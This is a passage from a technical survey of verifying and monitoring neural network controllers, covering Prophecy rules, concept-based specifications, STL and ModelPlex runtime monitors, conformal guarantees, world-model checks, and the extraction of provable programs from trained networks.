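where F is the network. Their example has two inputs and two layers of ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)
y₁ = g₁ − g₂ and y₂ = g₂ − g₁

The network outputs class 1 if y₁ > y₂. Suppose h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Then g₁ = 0.5h₁, which is positive, and g₂ = 0, so the network must output class 1. This pattern occurs exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so it also gives a contract on the inputs.

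The pattern "g₁ on, g₂ off" implies class 1 too, and it covers more inputs. For example, the input (1, 0) turns on both h₁ and h₂ but still gives g₁ = 0.3 and g₂ = 0. Patterns in later layers can thus group inputs that look different but that the network processes similarly. For images, this grouping replaces the missing formula over pixels.

Prophecy finds patterns in larger networks by running them on many inputs and recording the neuron activations in one layer. It trains a decision tree to predict from these activations whether the output has a given property. Each path to a leaf whose examples all have the same outcome becomes a candidate rule, which a solver then tries to prove.

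In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) released an implementation that automates these steps and also allows thresholds other than zero. They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits. The solver Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the network's last layer, whose ten neurons are the scores for the ten digits, so the proof had to cover little of the network. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. Of the unseen images that matched this rule, 94.66% were 2s that the network classified correctly.

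The proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules appear to. Marabou checks each rule only for pixel and neuron values within the ranges found in the training images that match it. If the proof fails, the tool narrows these ranges, eventually to a single image if necessary. At that point the proof always succeeds, but it covers only that image.

A proved pattern σ can split a larger proof in two. To show that an input condition A guarantees an output condition B, engineers can prove that A implies σ in the first part of the network and that σ implies B in the rest. Gopinath and colleagues used this method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which receive distances, angles and speeds as numbers, so A is easy to write. For TaxiNet, A would again have to describe images.

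TaxiNet also shows a limit on P. A solver can prove that an estimate lies between two numbers, but it can't prove that the estimate is within a metre of the true position, because that position isn't a function of the network's values. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used Prophecy's rules on TaxiNet without a proof, to look for patterns that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern, with eight conditions on neurons, matched 755 of the 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all 755.

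They then used the most common patterns as a guard that rejects an image and requests another, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. The average error on the rest was 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees, compared with 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees for all images. In the Markov chain, the guard lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.91% to about 0.40% over three moves, and from about 21% to 14% over 29 moves. The chance of an abort is tiny, but only because the model assumes that each new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing. If dirt on the lens caused the first rejection, the guard would probably reject the next nine images too.

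In the 2025 tool paper, Gopinath and colleagues also tested Prophecy on CLIP, the network trained on images and text that SRI proposed as a specification for smaller classifiers. They looked for patterns that distinguish images of cars and trucks that CLIP labelled correctly from those it labelled wrongly. The rules made no false predictions on the training images. On the test images, CLIP was correct for 67.0% of those that matched the best rule for correct labels. But the reported recall figures imply that CLIP labelled 100 test images correctly and 49 wrongly, which is 67.1% correct overall, so the rule was no better than always predicting "correct". The training set had fewer than 400 images, which is probably too few to choose reliably among 263,168 neuron values. The same work cut the running time of Prophecy's runtime checks by about 70% on average.

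### Specifications in words

A pattern of neurons is precise, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the network has a sensible reason for its answer. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write specifications with concepts such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". Their language has two kinds of basic statement: that the network predicts a certain class, and that one concept is stronger in an image than another. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

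predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

means that whenever the network predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears.

CLIP supplies the meaning of the concepts. It converts both images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, or vectors, and its training makes the vectors of an image and a matching caption point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes, as follows:

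1. Write several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average their CLIP vectors.
2. Take the vector w that ResNet18 computes for an image just before its last layer. Fit a matrix M and a vector d so that Mw + d is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image.
3. Measure the strength of a concept by the cosine of the angle between Mw + d and the concept's vector.

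To check the truck rule, a solver searches for a vector w for which ResNet18 predicts "truck" and ears are at least as strong as wheels. The first condition is linear because ResNet18's last layer is linear, and the second is linear because the length of Mw + d appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Each check took at most a few seconds because it did not involve CLIP's image network or the earlier layers of ResNet18.

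The search also needs limits on w, since most vectors don't correspond to any meaningful image. Mangal and colleagues tried boxes that contain the vectors of all images classified as trucks, then of only the correctly classified ones, then of smaller groups found with Prophecy. The rules failed by less in the smaller boxes, but every rule held in full only when the box contained a single vector. Mangal and colleagues conclude that such properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the failures to vectors that lie inside a box but that no real image would produce.

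### Does the proof depend on an unverified model?

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the map from images to concepts. That map comes from CLIP, which nobody has verified. If CLIP's vector for "wheels" responded to roads instead, the solver could prove "wheels > ears" for trucks without establishing anything about wheels.

To support the map, they listed pairs of concepts for each class in which one should be stronger, such as wheels over wings for trucks, and measured how often the test images matched. For trucks, the match rate was consistently high except in pairs involving "text". This is good evidence that the map works on ordinary photographs. The test couldn't reveal a confusion between wheels and roads, though, because most photographs of trucks contain both. Using trucks without visible wheels, or empty roads, would check for that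 confusion more directly.

The map fitted from ResNet18's vectors to CLIP's adds another source of error, because it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on the test images. In one example, CLIP classified a plane correctly, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship, and the vector mapped from ResNet18 also gave "ship". Mangal and colleagues cite this as evidence that the two networks' vectors don't match exactly. But "ship" is arguably the right result when the aim is to analyse ResNet18, because a map that corrected ResNet18's mistakes would hide them.

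The objection doesn't apply equally to the other methods. The Markov chain relies on images with known positions instead of a second network, so engineers can improve it by collecting more data. The derived assumption needs no model of perception, but nobody has proved that TaxiNet meets it. Prophecy's proofs depend only on the network and the solver, but they can't relate an estimate to the aircraft's true position.

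Concepts would also be hard to use for TaxiNet's main task, measuring a distance, given the weakness in quantitative reasoning that Jha noted in SRI's work. Concepts such as "wet surface" or "centreline hidden" are probably more suitable, since they could be used to specify when the measured error rates apply. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking concept rules on each image as it arrives. There would then be no need to choose a box, because every vector would come from a real image.

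## Runtime monitoring with extracted specifications

A runtime monitor can use formulas from a safety proof to check the proof's assumptions, such as the available braking or the timing of commands. Warning of a violation is harder when the car can't measure it, for example when its only estimate of the gap comes from the camera network whose errors could cause the violation. Engineers then have to learn the formula from data, and some of the alarms will be wrong.

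### Evaluating a formula as the signal grows

An STL formula about the next 4 seconds may have no definite truth value after 1 second. An online monitor can deal with this by keeping a range for the final robustness, which narrows as samples arrive. These are the ranges for the car that starts 30 metres from an obstacle at 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s²:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
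| Gap at least 5 m for 4 s | −5 to 25 | −5 to 14.5 | −5 to 7 | −5 to 2.5 | 1 |
| Speed 2 m/s or less within 3 s | −10 to 2 | −7 to 2 | −4 to 2 | −1 | −1 |

Neither the gap nor the speed can be negative, so the robustness of "gap ≥ 5" is at least −5 and the robustness of "speed ≤ 2" is at most 2. The monitor gives a verdict once the whole range of possible robustness values lies on one side of zero. For the speed requirement, that happens at 3 seconds, after the deadline has passed.

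A monitor that takes the physics into account can reach a verdict earlier. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 3 m/s², a car at 12 m/s will still be moving at 3 m/s or more after 3 seconds, so the monitor can raise the alarm at the start.

The calculation needs little memory. To track the lowest value in a moving window, the monitor can discard a sample as soon as a newer one is at least as low, because the older sample can never be the minimum again.

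A monitor cannot always reach a verdict on a formula while the car is running. A single gap under 5 metres refutes "the gap is always at least 5 metres", but no run can confirm it. "The gap eventually stays above 5 metres" can be neither confirmed nor refuted during a run. To monitor such a formula, engineers have to treat the latest sample as if it were the last.

STL is also awkward for describing the shape of a signal. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, give the example of overshoot, where the formula has to describe how the target value changes, usually as a sudden step, and then limit the signal in a window after the change. Their language, S2TL, can refer to how strongly a signal varies at given frequencies.

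Researchers compared STL and S2TL on requirements for a drone and an aircraft. The STL versions applied only when the target changed in steps, while the S2TL versions also applied when it changed gradually. S2TL also tolerated constant offsets and high-frequency noise much better. The S2TL monitor works on complete recordings, so it can't yet raise an alarm during flight.

### Deriving the conditions from a proof

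*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a proof about a model to work out what to monitor. Its running example is a water tank that holds x litres and must not overflow its maximum of m. At least every T seconds, the controller sets the net flow into the tank, f, in litres per second. The proof succeeds if the controller never chooses an f above (m − x)/T, because the tank then can't overflow before the next decision.

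With a plus sign for the values at the end of a step, the condition that each step must meet is:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T
x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The first line limits the controller, the second describes the physics, and the third covers timing and states that the volume of water can't be negative. If a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and T is 1 second, the flow may be at most 0.5 litres per second. If a learned controller chooses 0.8, the monitor can reject the command before the valve moves. If it chooses 0.4 and the tank holds 10 litres a second later instead of 9.9, the command was acceptable but the volume did not match the model's prediction.

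Monitoring the requirement x ≤ m would be simpler, but it would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Monitoring the invariant used in the proof would also raise the alarm late, after the system had left the invariant set and the proof no longer covered the controller.

To derive the condition automatically, Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to try to show that the model can get from the old state to the new one. The proof can't succeed for every pair of states, but the attempt removes the loops, choices and differential equations, leaving arithmetic statements that are true for some pairs and false for others. These statements become the monitor, which completes the proof at each step by filling in the measured numbers.

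Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step so far has satisfied the monitor's condition, the current state is safe. Evaluating the condition takes time proportional to its length, although preparing it beforehand can take a great deal of computation. To account for rounding errors, the monitor calculates with small intervals instead of single numbers, which can cause an unnecessary alarm but not a missed one.

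The method produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks a command before the actuators receive it.
- The model monitor checks whether the last measured change fits the model.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the state unsafe before the next check.

Even a slight sensor error would violate the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so a practical model has to allow a range of measurements and disturbances. A wider range causes fewer unnecessary alarms, but the safety proof has to hold for the entire range.

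None of this depends on how the controller works. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using the same monitors to guard a learned controller during and after training. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the verified model into machine code that receives the learned controller's commands and rejects the unsafe ones. With the extracted rule u = −x from the hand-worked loop, such a guard could check that |u + x| ≤ ε and send −x whenever the network's command fails the check. The proof would then hold even if engineers had tested that error bound only on samples.

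Platzer says this reduces the safety-relevant control error to zero, but only if the sensing error has a known limit. He calls finding such limits the true challenge. The TaxiNet monitor avoided this problem only under the assumptions that the starting position was known and the aircraft's motion had no randomness.

### Switching in time

An alarm helps only if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Let τ be the longest possible time between a condition failing and the fallback taking effect, including the wait for the next check, the computation and the brakes' response. Engineers must prove that, whatever commands the network outputs during τ, the system ends up in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

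For the braking car, the worst command is full acceleration, so the monitor must intervene while the hand-written rule's condition still holds with τ substituted for the time between commands. At 20 m/s, lengthening the delay from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds raises the required gap from 47.8 to 59.4 metres.

The proof also requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model between checks. Mitsch and Platzer assume such a limit, along with a maximum time between checks. Without the limit, the monitors still detect departures when they sample the system, but the fallback is not guaranteed to keep it safe.

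The fallback may depend on the same condition that has failed. Suppose the alarm sounds because a wet road has reduced the available braking from 5 to 3 m/s². With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs 88.8 metres to stop. If the fallback started 59.4 metres from the obstacle, as the dry-road proof allows, the car would hit it. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback for the worst surface on which the car may drive, or make sure that the car slows down before reaching that surface.

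### Learning to predict a hidden violation

A simulator records the true distance to an obstacle, which a car on the road may not be able to measure. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, use this to learn formulas over signals that the car does have:

1. Run many simulations, and record both the true state and the observable signals, such as features of the camera image.
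2. Label each run safe or unsafe by checking the safety requirement on the true state.
3. Cut the last h steps off the observable signals but keep the label. The formula then has to predict the outcome from what came earlier.
4. Search for an STL formula that is true of the safe recordings and false of the unsafe ones.
5. Repeat the search on other batches of runs, and combine the formulas.

The user provides a grammar that determines which signals and operators the formulas may contain. The search picks a random formula from this grammar and fits its thresholds and time bounds, then repeatedly replaces a random part and refits the numbers. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a formula that scores worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/temp), where temp is a temperature that falls over time. This technique, simulated annealing, explores widely at first and becomes more selective later.

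Unsafe runs are rare, so the choice of cost matters a great deal. If 95% of the runs are safe, a formula that is true of everything makes only 5% errors, and a learner that counts errors will be satisfied with it. Nesterini and colleagues instead add up a cost for the false alarms and a cost for the missed violations. Each consists of

- the share of that class that the formula gets wrong
- half the average size of the robustness on those errors, so that confident mistakes cost more
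- a penalty of 2 if the share is above 70%.

A formula that is true of every run misses all the unsafe ones, so its penalty is at least 3, compared with at most 1.2 for a formula that misclassifies 10% of each class.

To combine the formulas, Nesterini and colleagues add up their robustness values and predict a violation if the total isn't positive. Suppose three formulas have robustness 0.02, 0.03 and −0.30 on a recording. A majority vote would classify the recording as safe, but the sum is −0.25, so the monitor raises an alarm. An alternative is to follow only the formula with the largest absolute robustness. Both methods require comparable robustness values, so the team first rescales every signal to the range 0 to 1.

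### Two driving studies

In the first study, a car follows a black car through intersections, and the true distance between them must stay between 5 and 15 metres. A neural network estimates the difference in their headings from camera images, and a coloured box beside the road can cause errors in this estimate. In the second study, the car has to change lanes before it touches the traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle.

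Each study had 2,000 runs for training and 400 for testing. About 15% of the runs were unsafe in the first study and 5% in the second. Each monitor combined ten formulas, and the prediction came 100 simulation steps before the end of the run. Nesterini and colleagues trained their monitors ten times and report averages:

| Method | Following: violations caught | Following: alarms that were right | Cones: violations caught | Cones: alarms that were right |
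|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of robustness | 77% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| Largest robustness | 77% | 95% | 87% | 71% |
| Decision trees with majority vote | 0% | no alarms | 4% | 100% |
| STL formula from a decision tree | 0% | no alarms | 0% | no alarms |
| STL formulas by enumeration | 3% | 12% | 4% | 33% |

In the following study, the monitor that adds up robustness caught an average of 53 of 69 unsafe runs. The reported precision implies about three false alarms in 331 safe runs.

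The results for the cones vary more between repetitions than the table suggests. The monitor's average accuracy was 93%, or about 28 wrong verdicts in 400. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 94%. Nearly all the wrong verdicts must have been false alarms, because the monitor missed so few violations. If 81% of the alarms had been right in every repetition, there would have been only five or six false alarms, so a few of the ten repetitions must have produced monitors that raised far more.

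According to Nesterini and colleagues, the three baselines performed badly because they minimised the overall number of errors. The comparison is good evidence for using a training objective that accounts for rare violations. It is weaker evidence that formulas predict better than trees, since someone could train a tree with a similar objective. The new method was also much slower to train, taking about 16 hours for the following study compared with about one hour for the decision trees, although this doesn't affect the speed of the finished monitor.

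Each formula contained at most seven operators and predicates. One from the following study was

F[321,∞) G (black pixels < 37.6)

which means that, at some point after step 321, the number of black pixels in the image drops below 38 and stays there. On a recording that ends, "eventually always" is true exactly when the last sample meets the condition. In a run of more than 321 steps, the formula therefore just tests the latest image. The example from the cones study also reduces to a test of the latest image, namely whether the second-largest box that the object detector has drawn is big enough. If it isn't, the car has probably not recognised all the cones yet.

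Such tests are easy to read, which makes a weakness easy to spot. The car in front was always black, so a count of black pixels partly measures how much of the image the car fills, and the formula might fail if the car in front were white.

The error rates also describe only one verdict per run, at a point the experimenters chose by counting back from the end. On the road, nobody knows in advance when a violation will occur, so a monitor has to give a verdict at every step and has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

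The monitors still worked well when Nesterini and colleagues changed h to 50 or 150 steps. Prediction in the cones study was perfect with 50 steps, but they suggest that 50 steps may be too little time to avoid a crash. For a monitor that triggers a fallback, h must be longer than the switching time τ.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

The decision trees in the comparison follow a method by Torfah and colleagues, who wanted to detect when a car is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work safely, such as motorways in daylight. Engineers often write these conditions by hand, but if the system has a learned component, nobody may know their exact limits.

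Torfah and colleagues therefore learn the boundary from simulations. Their monitor reads a sequence of observations and predicts whether the car is about to leave the domain. They also search for cases that a candidate monitor gets wrong and use these to improve it. Nesterini and colleagues learn from a fixed set of runs and leave this kind of active search to future work.

Nesterini and colleagues' trees had 100 to 200 nodes in the study on following and 30 to 120 in the study on cones. Ten formulas of at most seven symbols each are much easier to inspect. But a short formula about an obscure quantity may still be hard to interpret, so the user has to put meaningful signals in the grammar. Nesterini and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who did not help design the grammar understand the formulas.

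### Why most alarms may be false

Violations were far more common in these simulations than they would be on the road. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 time windows precedes a violation, and that a monitor detects 95% of those windows and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In a million windows:

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before a violation | 1,000 | 950 |
| All others | 999,000 | 19,980 |

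Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct. At one window per second, the monitor would raise about 72 false alarms per hour.

Catching every violation would raise the share of correct alarms to only 4.8%, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

In the following study, about one test run in six was unsafe, and 95% of the alarms were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Nesterini and colleagues varied the proportion of unsafe training runs and found little effect, but the lowest proportion they tried was 2.5%.

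How much false alarms matter depends on the response they trigger. A car can ease off the accelerator several times an hour without much harm, but frequent emergency braking on a motorway would be dangerous. A monitor with many false alarms could therefore trigger a mild response first, or check a second sensor. The second sensor helps only if it is unlikely to be wrong at the same time as the monitor. For the same reason, requiring alarms in two consecutive windows may achieve little if errors persist from one image to the next.

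### Guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a margin with a guaranteed failure rate. It doesn't require a model of the car or any knowledge of how the predictor works. Suppose a network forecasts the smallest gap over the next 3 seconds:

1. Record 99 drives that were not used for training, and choose one moment at random from each.
2. Calculate by how much the forecast exceeded the true smallest gap at each moment.
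3. Sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, which might be 1.8 metres.
4. On a new drive, raise an alarm if the forecast is below 6.8 metres, the required 5 metres plus the margin.

The counting argument for a tight formula fitted to recorded drives also applies here, under the same conditions. The new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error is at most 5%. A violation without an alarm requires such an error, so its probability is also at most 5%.

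The guarantee is weak when violations are rare. If only 1% of the chosen moments precede a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses a violation in only 1% of cases, so it also meets the 5% limit. To catch 95% of violations, engineers must calibrate on unsafe runs alone, and they need at least 19.

The 69 unsafe test runs in Nesterini and colleagues' study would be enough to set an alarm threshold. Engineers could sort the runs' total robustness values and raise an alarm for any new run whose value is at or below the 67th lowest. A new unsafe run from the same simulator would then trigger an alarm with a probability of at least 67/70, or about 96%. The study's monitor catches 77% of unsafe runs with its threshold at zero, so the new threshold would be higher and would cause more false alarms. Nesterini and colleagues leave statistical guarantees to future work.

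The guarantee depends on new drives resembling the calibration drives. If the 99 calibration drives took place in summer, a new drive in snow is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the old and new conditions, the failure rate is still at most 5% + δ, so a δ of 10% raises the bound from 5% to 15%. But δ is hard to measure for camera images, and without a value for it, there is no useful bound on the failure rate.

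The monitor can itself cause such a change, because once its alarms start to slow the car down, the car enters situations that were rare in the calibration data. Some methods widen the margin after each miss, which controls the long-run rate of misses even when conditions change. These methods may suit forecasts of energy use better than collision warnings, where a single miss can be fatal.

Conformal guarantees are easier to justify before deployment, when the user can choose how to draw the inputs, than on the road, where traffic and weather determine them. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 verification competition, allows this choice when it tests a network in isolation.

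### Checking the world model by its predictions

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) separates a car's actions from its perception. Perception builds a world model, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and likely intentions. If the world model is accurate, conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe. The guards described by Mitsch and Platzer could do this check, so the main concern is the world model's accuracy.

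The model can be inexact as long as it is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world. It can place the obstacle a little closer than it really is, but not farther away.

A simple monitor could use its own sensors instead of the world model. Jha and colleagues recommend this for emergency braking and for checking the operational design domain. But such a monitor has no access to the car's plan. If the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, for example, a separate lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist.

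The world model is itself checked by comparing its predictions with what the sensors report next. A small error confirms the model and leads to a small update. A large error is a surprise, and a second layer of software has to find the cause. It can briefly ignore a faulty sensor, correct the model, or change the car's situation, for instance by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the camera.

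Suppose the camera has identified a van and then, at closer range, reports a bicycle, which is actually a picture painted on the van's rear doors. The report is a surprise because the model predicted a van. If the second layer contains the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on this motorway, it can keep the van in the model.

The second layer can also add objects that no sensor has detected. If a truck blocks the view, the layer can place a possible car behind it, so that the planner avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if the car were there. Such additions make the model more cautious, so a mistaken one can't make it less safe.

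Jha and colleagues use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as an example of a system that did not compare new sensor reports with an existing model. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never predicted her path correctly. A system that compared each new report with an existing model would have kept her earlier positions.

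The main weakness is that a consistent error produces no surprise. If a network never detects red cars, the world model contains none and predicts none, and the sensor readings match the prediction.

The braking car shows which errors of measurement the method would catch. Its true gap falls from 30 to 19.5 metres in the first second, and a wheel sensor correctly reports that it has travelled 10.5 metres:

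| Camera error | First report | Predicted after 1 s | Reported after 1 s | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 19.5 m | 19.5 m | 0 |
| Always 5 m too far | 35 m | 24.5 m | 24.5 m | 0 |
| Always 10% too far | 33 m | 22.5 m | 21.45 m | 1.05 m |

The 10% error shows up because the reported gap shrinks faster than the car travels. The constant 5-metre error uses up the entire safety distance but never shows up in this way. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, could reveal it.

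Jha and colleagues propose looking for consistent errors before deployment by comparing the world model with the true state in a simulator. They think a few million simulated miles could provide reasonable assurance, because these errors affect a large range of situations and so appear quickly. They cite estimates that demonstrating safety by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles. The figure of a few million is their judgement, since the paper is purely conceptual and includes no case study.

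In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, a later paper from the same line of work, Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about perception. They start from the position that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by machine learning. They outline guards and several layers of defence, and present prediction only as a possible way to build a model engineers can rely on.

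## Extracting verifiable programs from larger networks

The neural controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition have at most about 1,000 units, whereas large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A verifier can bound a controller's output over a short list of inputs, such as gap and speed, but a general-purpose model has no such list. Some researchers therefore want to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code instead.

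### Learn with a network, run the code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm, usually by training a network.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate the code.
4. Prove that the code satisfies the specification.

People would keep control of the specification, and AI systems would help them make it complete. For the third step, a language model could write the code directly, or a second AI system could study the trained network's weights, work out the algorithm and translate it into code. The second approach depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its computation.

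The computer would then run the proved code instead of the network, as it can run an extracted decision tree. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this need not reduce performance, because networks succeed because of how they learn. A small change to a weight changes the error slightly, so training can improve a network in many small steps, while a search through all possible programs lacks this gradual feedback. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software may run it just as fast.

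Nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote the code and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics. They would let AI systems write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

### From internal vectors to Python

Researchers had already extracted automata from recurrent networks, which update an internal vector after each input. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, go further and produce short Python programs. Tegmark is one of the authors. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

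1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Collect the internal vectors that occur in use, and look for a pattern that represents bits or integers.
4. Tabulate how each input changes those bits or integers, and search for a short formula that fits the table.

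In the third step, suppose the internal values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can store the integer k instead of the original value.

For a network that adds binary numbers, the internal vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. One was the output digit and the other was the carry. If b is the old carry and c and d are the next two digits, the extracted rules are

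new digit = b XOR c XOR d
new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method that children learn for adding in columns, and MIPS recovered it from the weights.

The second step makes the programs much easier to read. It turned the program for adding the last five numbers from a confusing mix of constants such as 198 and 483 into one that stores the five numbers and adds them.

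MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to infer the program from examples, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is a poor guide to current language models. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's score measures only extraction.

The tasks MIPS solved include a simulated mass on a spring, the task most like a control problem. MIPS failed on some other tasks because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. It also failed where the network stored continuous quantities, as in finding the most frequent number in a list.

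Michaud and colleagues then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers. They had to write the proof by hand. It covers only the program, and only tests show that the program matches the network, so the guarantee applies if engineers run the program instead of the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the adder a toy example but uses it to argue that such proofs are feasible enough for the law to require quantitative safety bounds on highly capable AI.

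### What a short proof costs

An alternative is to keep the network and use an understanding of its algorithm to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. Each has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, counting the entries in its matrices.

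A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each position in the input contributes to the answer. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the number it attends to.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy over all possible inputs:

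| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also treat most small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and relies on a mathematical property of these one-layer networks. For example, a network must be right on the sequence 3, 7, 10, 5 if it is right on every four-number sequence that has 10 as its largest number, 5 as its last, and at most one other value, either 3 or 7. These sequences include 3, 3, 10, 5 and 7, 7, 10, 5.

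The last two rows show how a bound can become loose even when the network doesn't change. The cruder version separately bounds two quantities that depend on the same input number, which allows that number to have two different values at once. The better version first separates out the number's average effect.

Shorter proofs also have to assume the worst about every part of the network that hasn't been explained. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, with only a small error in each. But they couldn't explain why the errors don't reinforce one another, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination, which made the bound worthless. They expect this problem to grow in larger networks, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates might be useful, but they would not provide the guarantee a safety proof needs.

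The first row also bears on Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controlling highly capable AI. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, the system can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a capable adversary may find the violation. This is right in principle, since checking every case is itself a proof, but a system can be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long to write down. Reading 20 numbers instead of four would raise the number of sequences to check from about 17 million to about 10³⁶.

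These bounds apply to the network itself, which is an advantage over MIPS. But a proved accuracy of 95% doesn't identify the inputs on which the network may fail. Verifying a car's braking system requires a guarantee for all the inputs that could lead to a collision.

### Programs from transformers in 2026

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate transformers into a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that the translation can be exact if the component that rescales the values in each layer behaves linearly. But the exact program grows exponentially with the size of the network, which makes it too large for a person to read.

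They therefore remove the parts that have little effect on the output and, where they can, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "look at the previous position". They accept the result as faithful if all its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

When a small transformer also worked on inputs longer than its training examples, the method often found a short program in it. One such program finds the most frequent symbol by counting, a kind of task on which MIPS had failed. The method failed on transformers that did not work on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those transformers rely on more entangled mechanisms, but a limitation of the method could also explain the failure.

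A program at the 90% threshold can disagree with the network on one input in ten. That level of agreement may be enough to understand the network's general approach, but not to apply a proof about the program to the network.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead design a transformer that is easy to translate into a program. Each attention unit fetches a value from one position, and each arithmetic unit usually has only two inputs. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice. To extract the program, they test whether each attention unit reads from a fixed distance back or picks the highest or lowest value in a window, and they fit a formula to each arithmetic unit. They report results comparable to those of MIPS on shared tasks, and their method can also handle continuous quantities.

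Such restrictions can make training harder. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines an earlier design of this kind on nine tasks and finds that accuracy can fall as the choices become discrete. Some extracted programs also scored perfectly on sampled tests but failed on counterexamples. Such errors are easier to look for in readable code, but ruling them out requires a proof.

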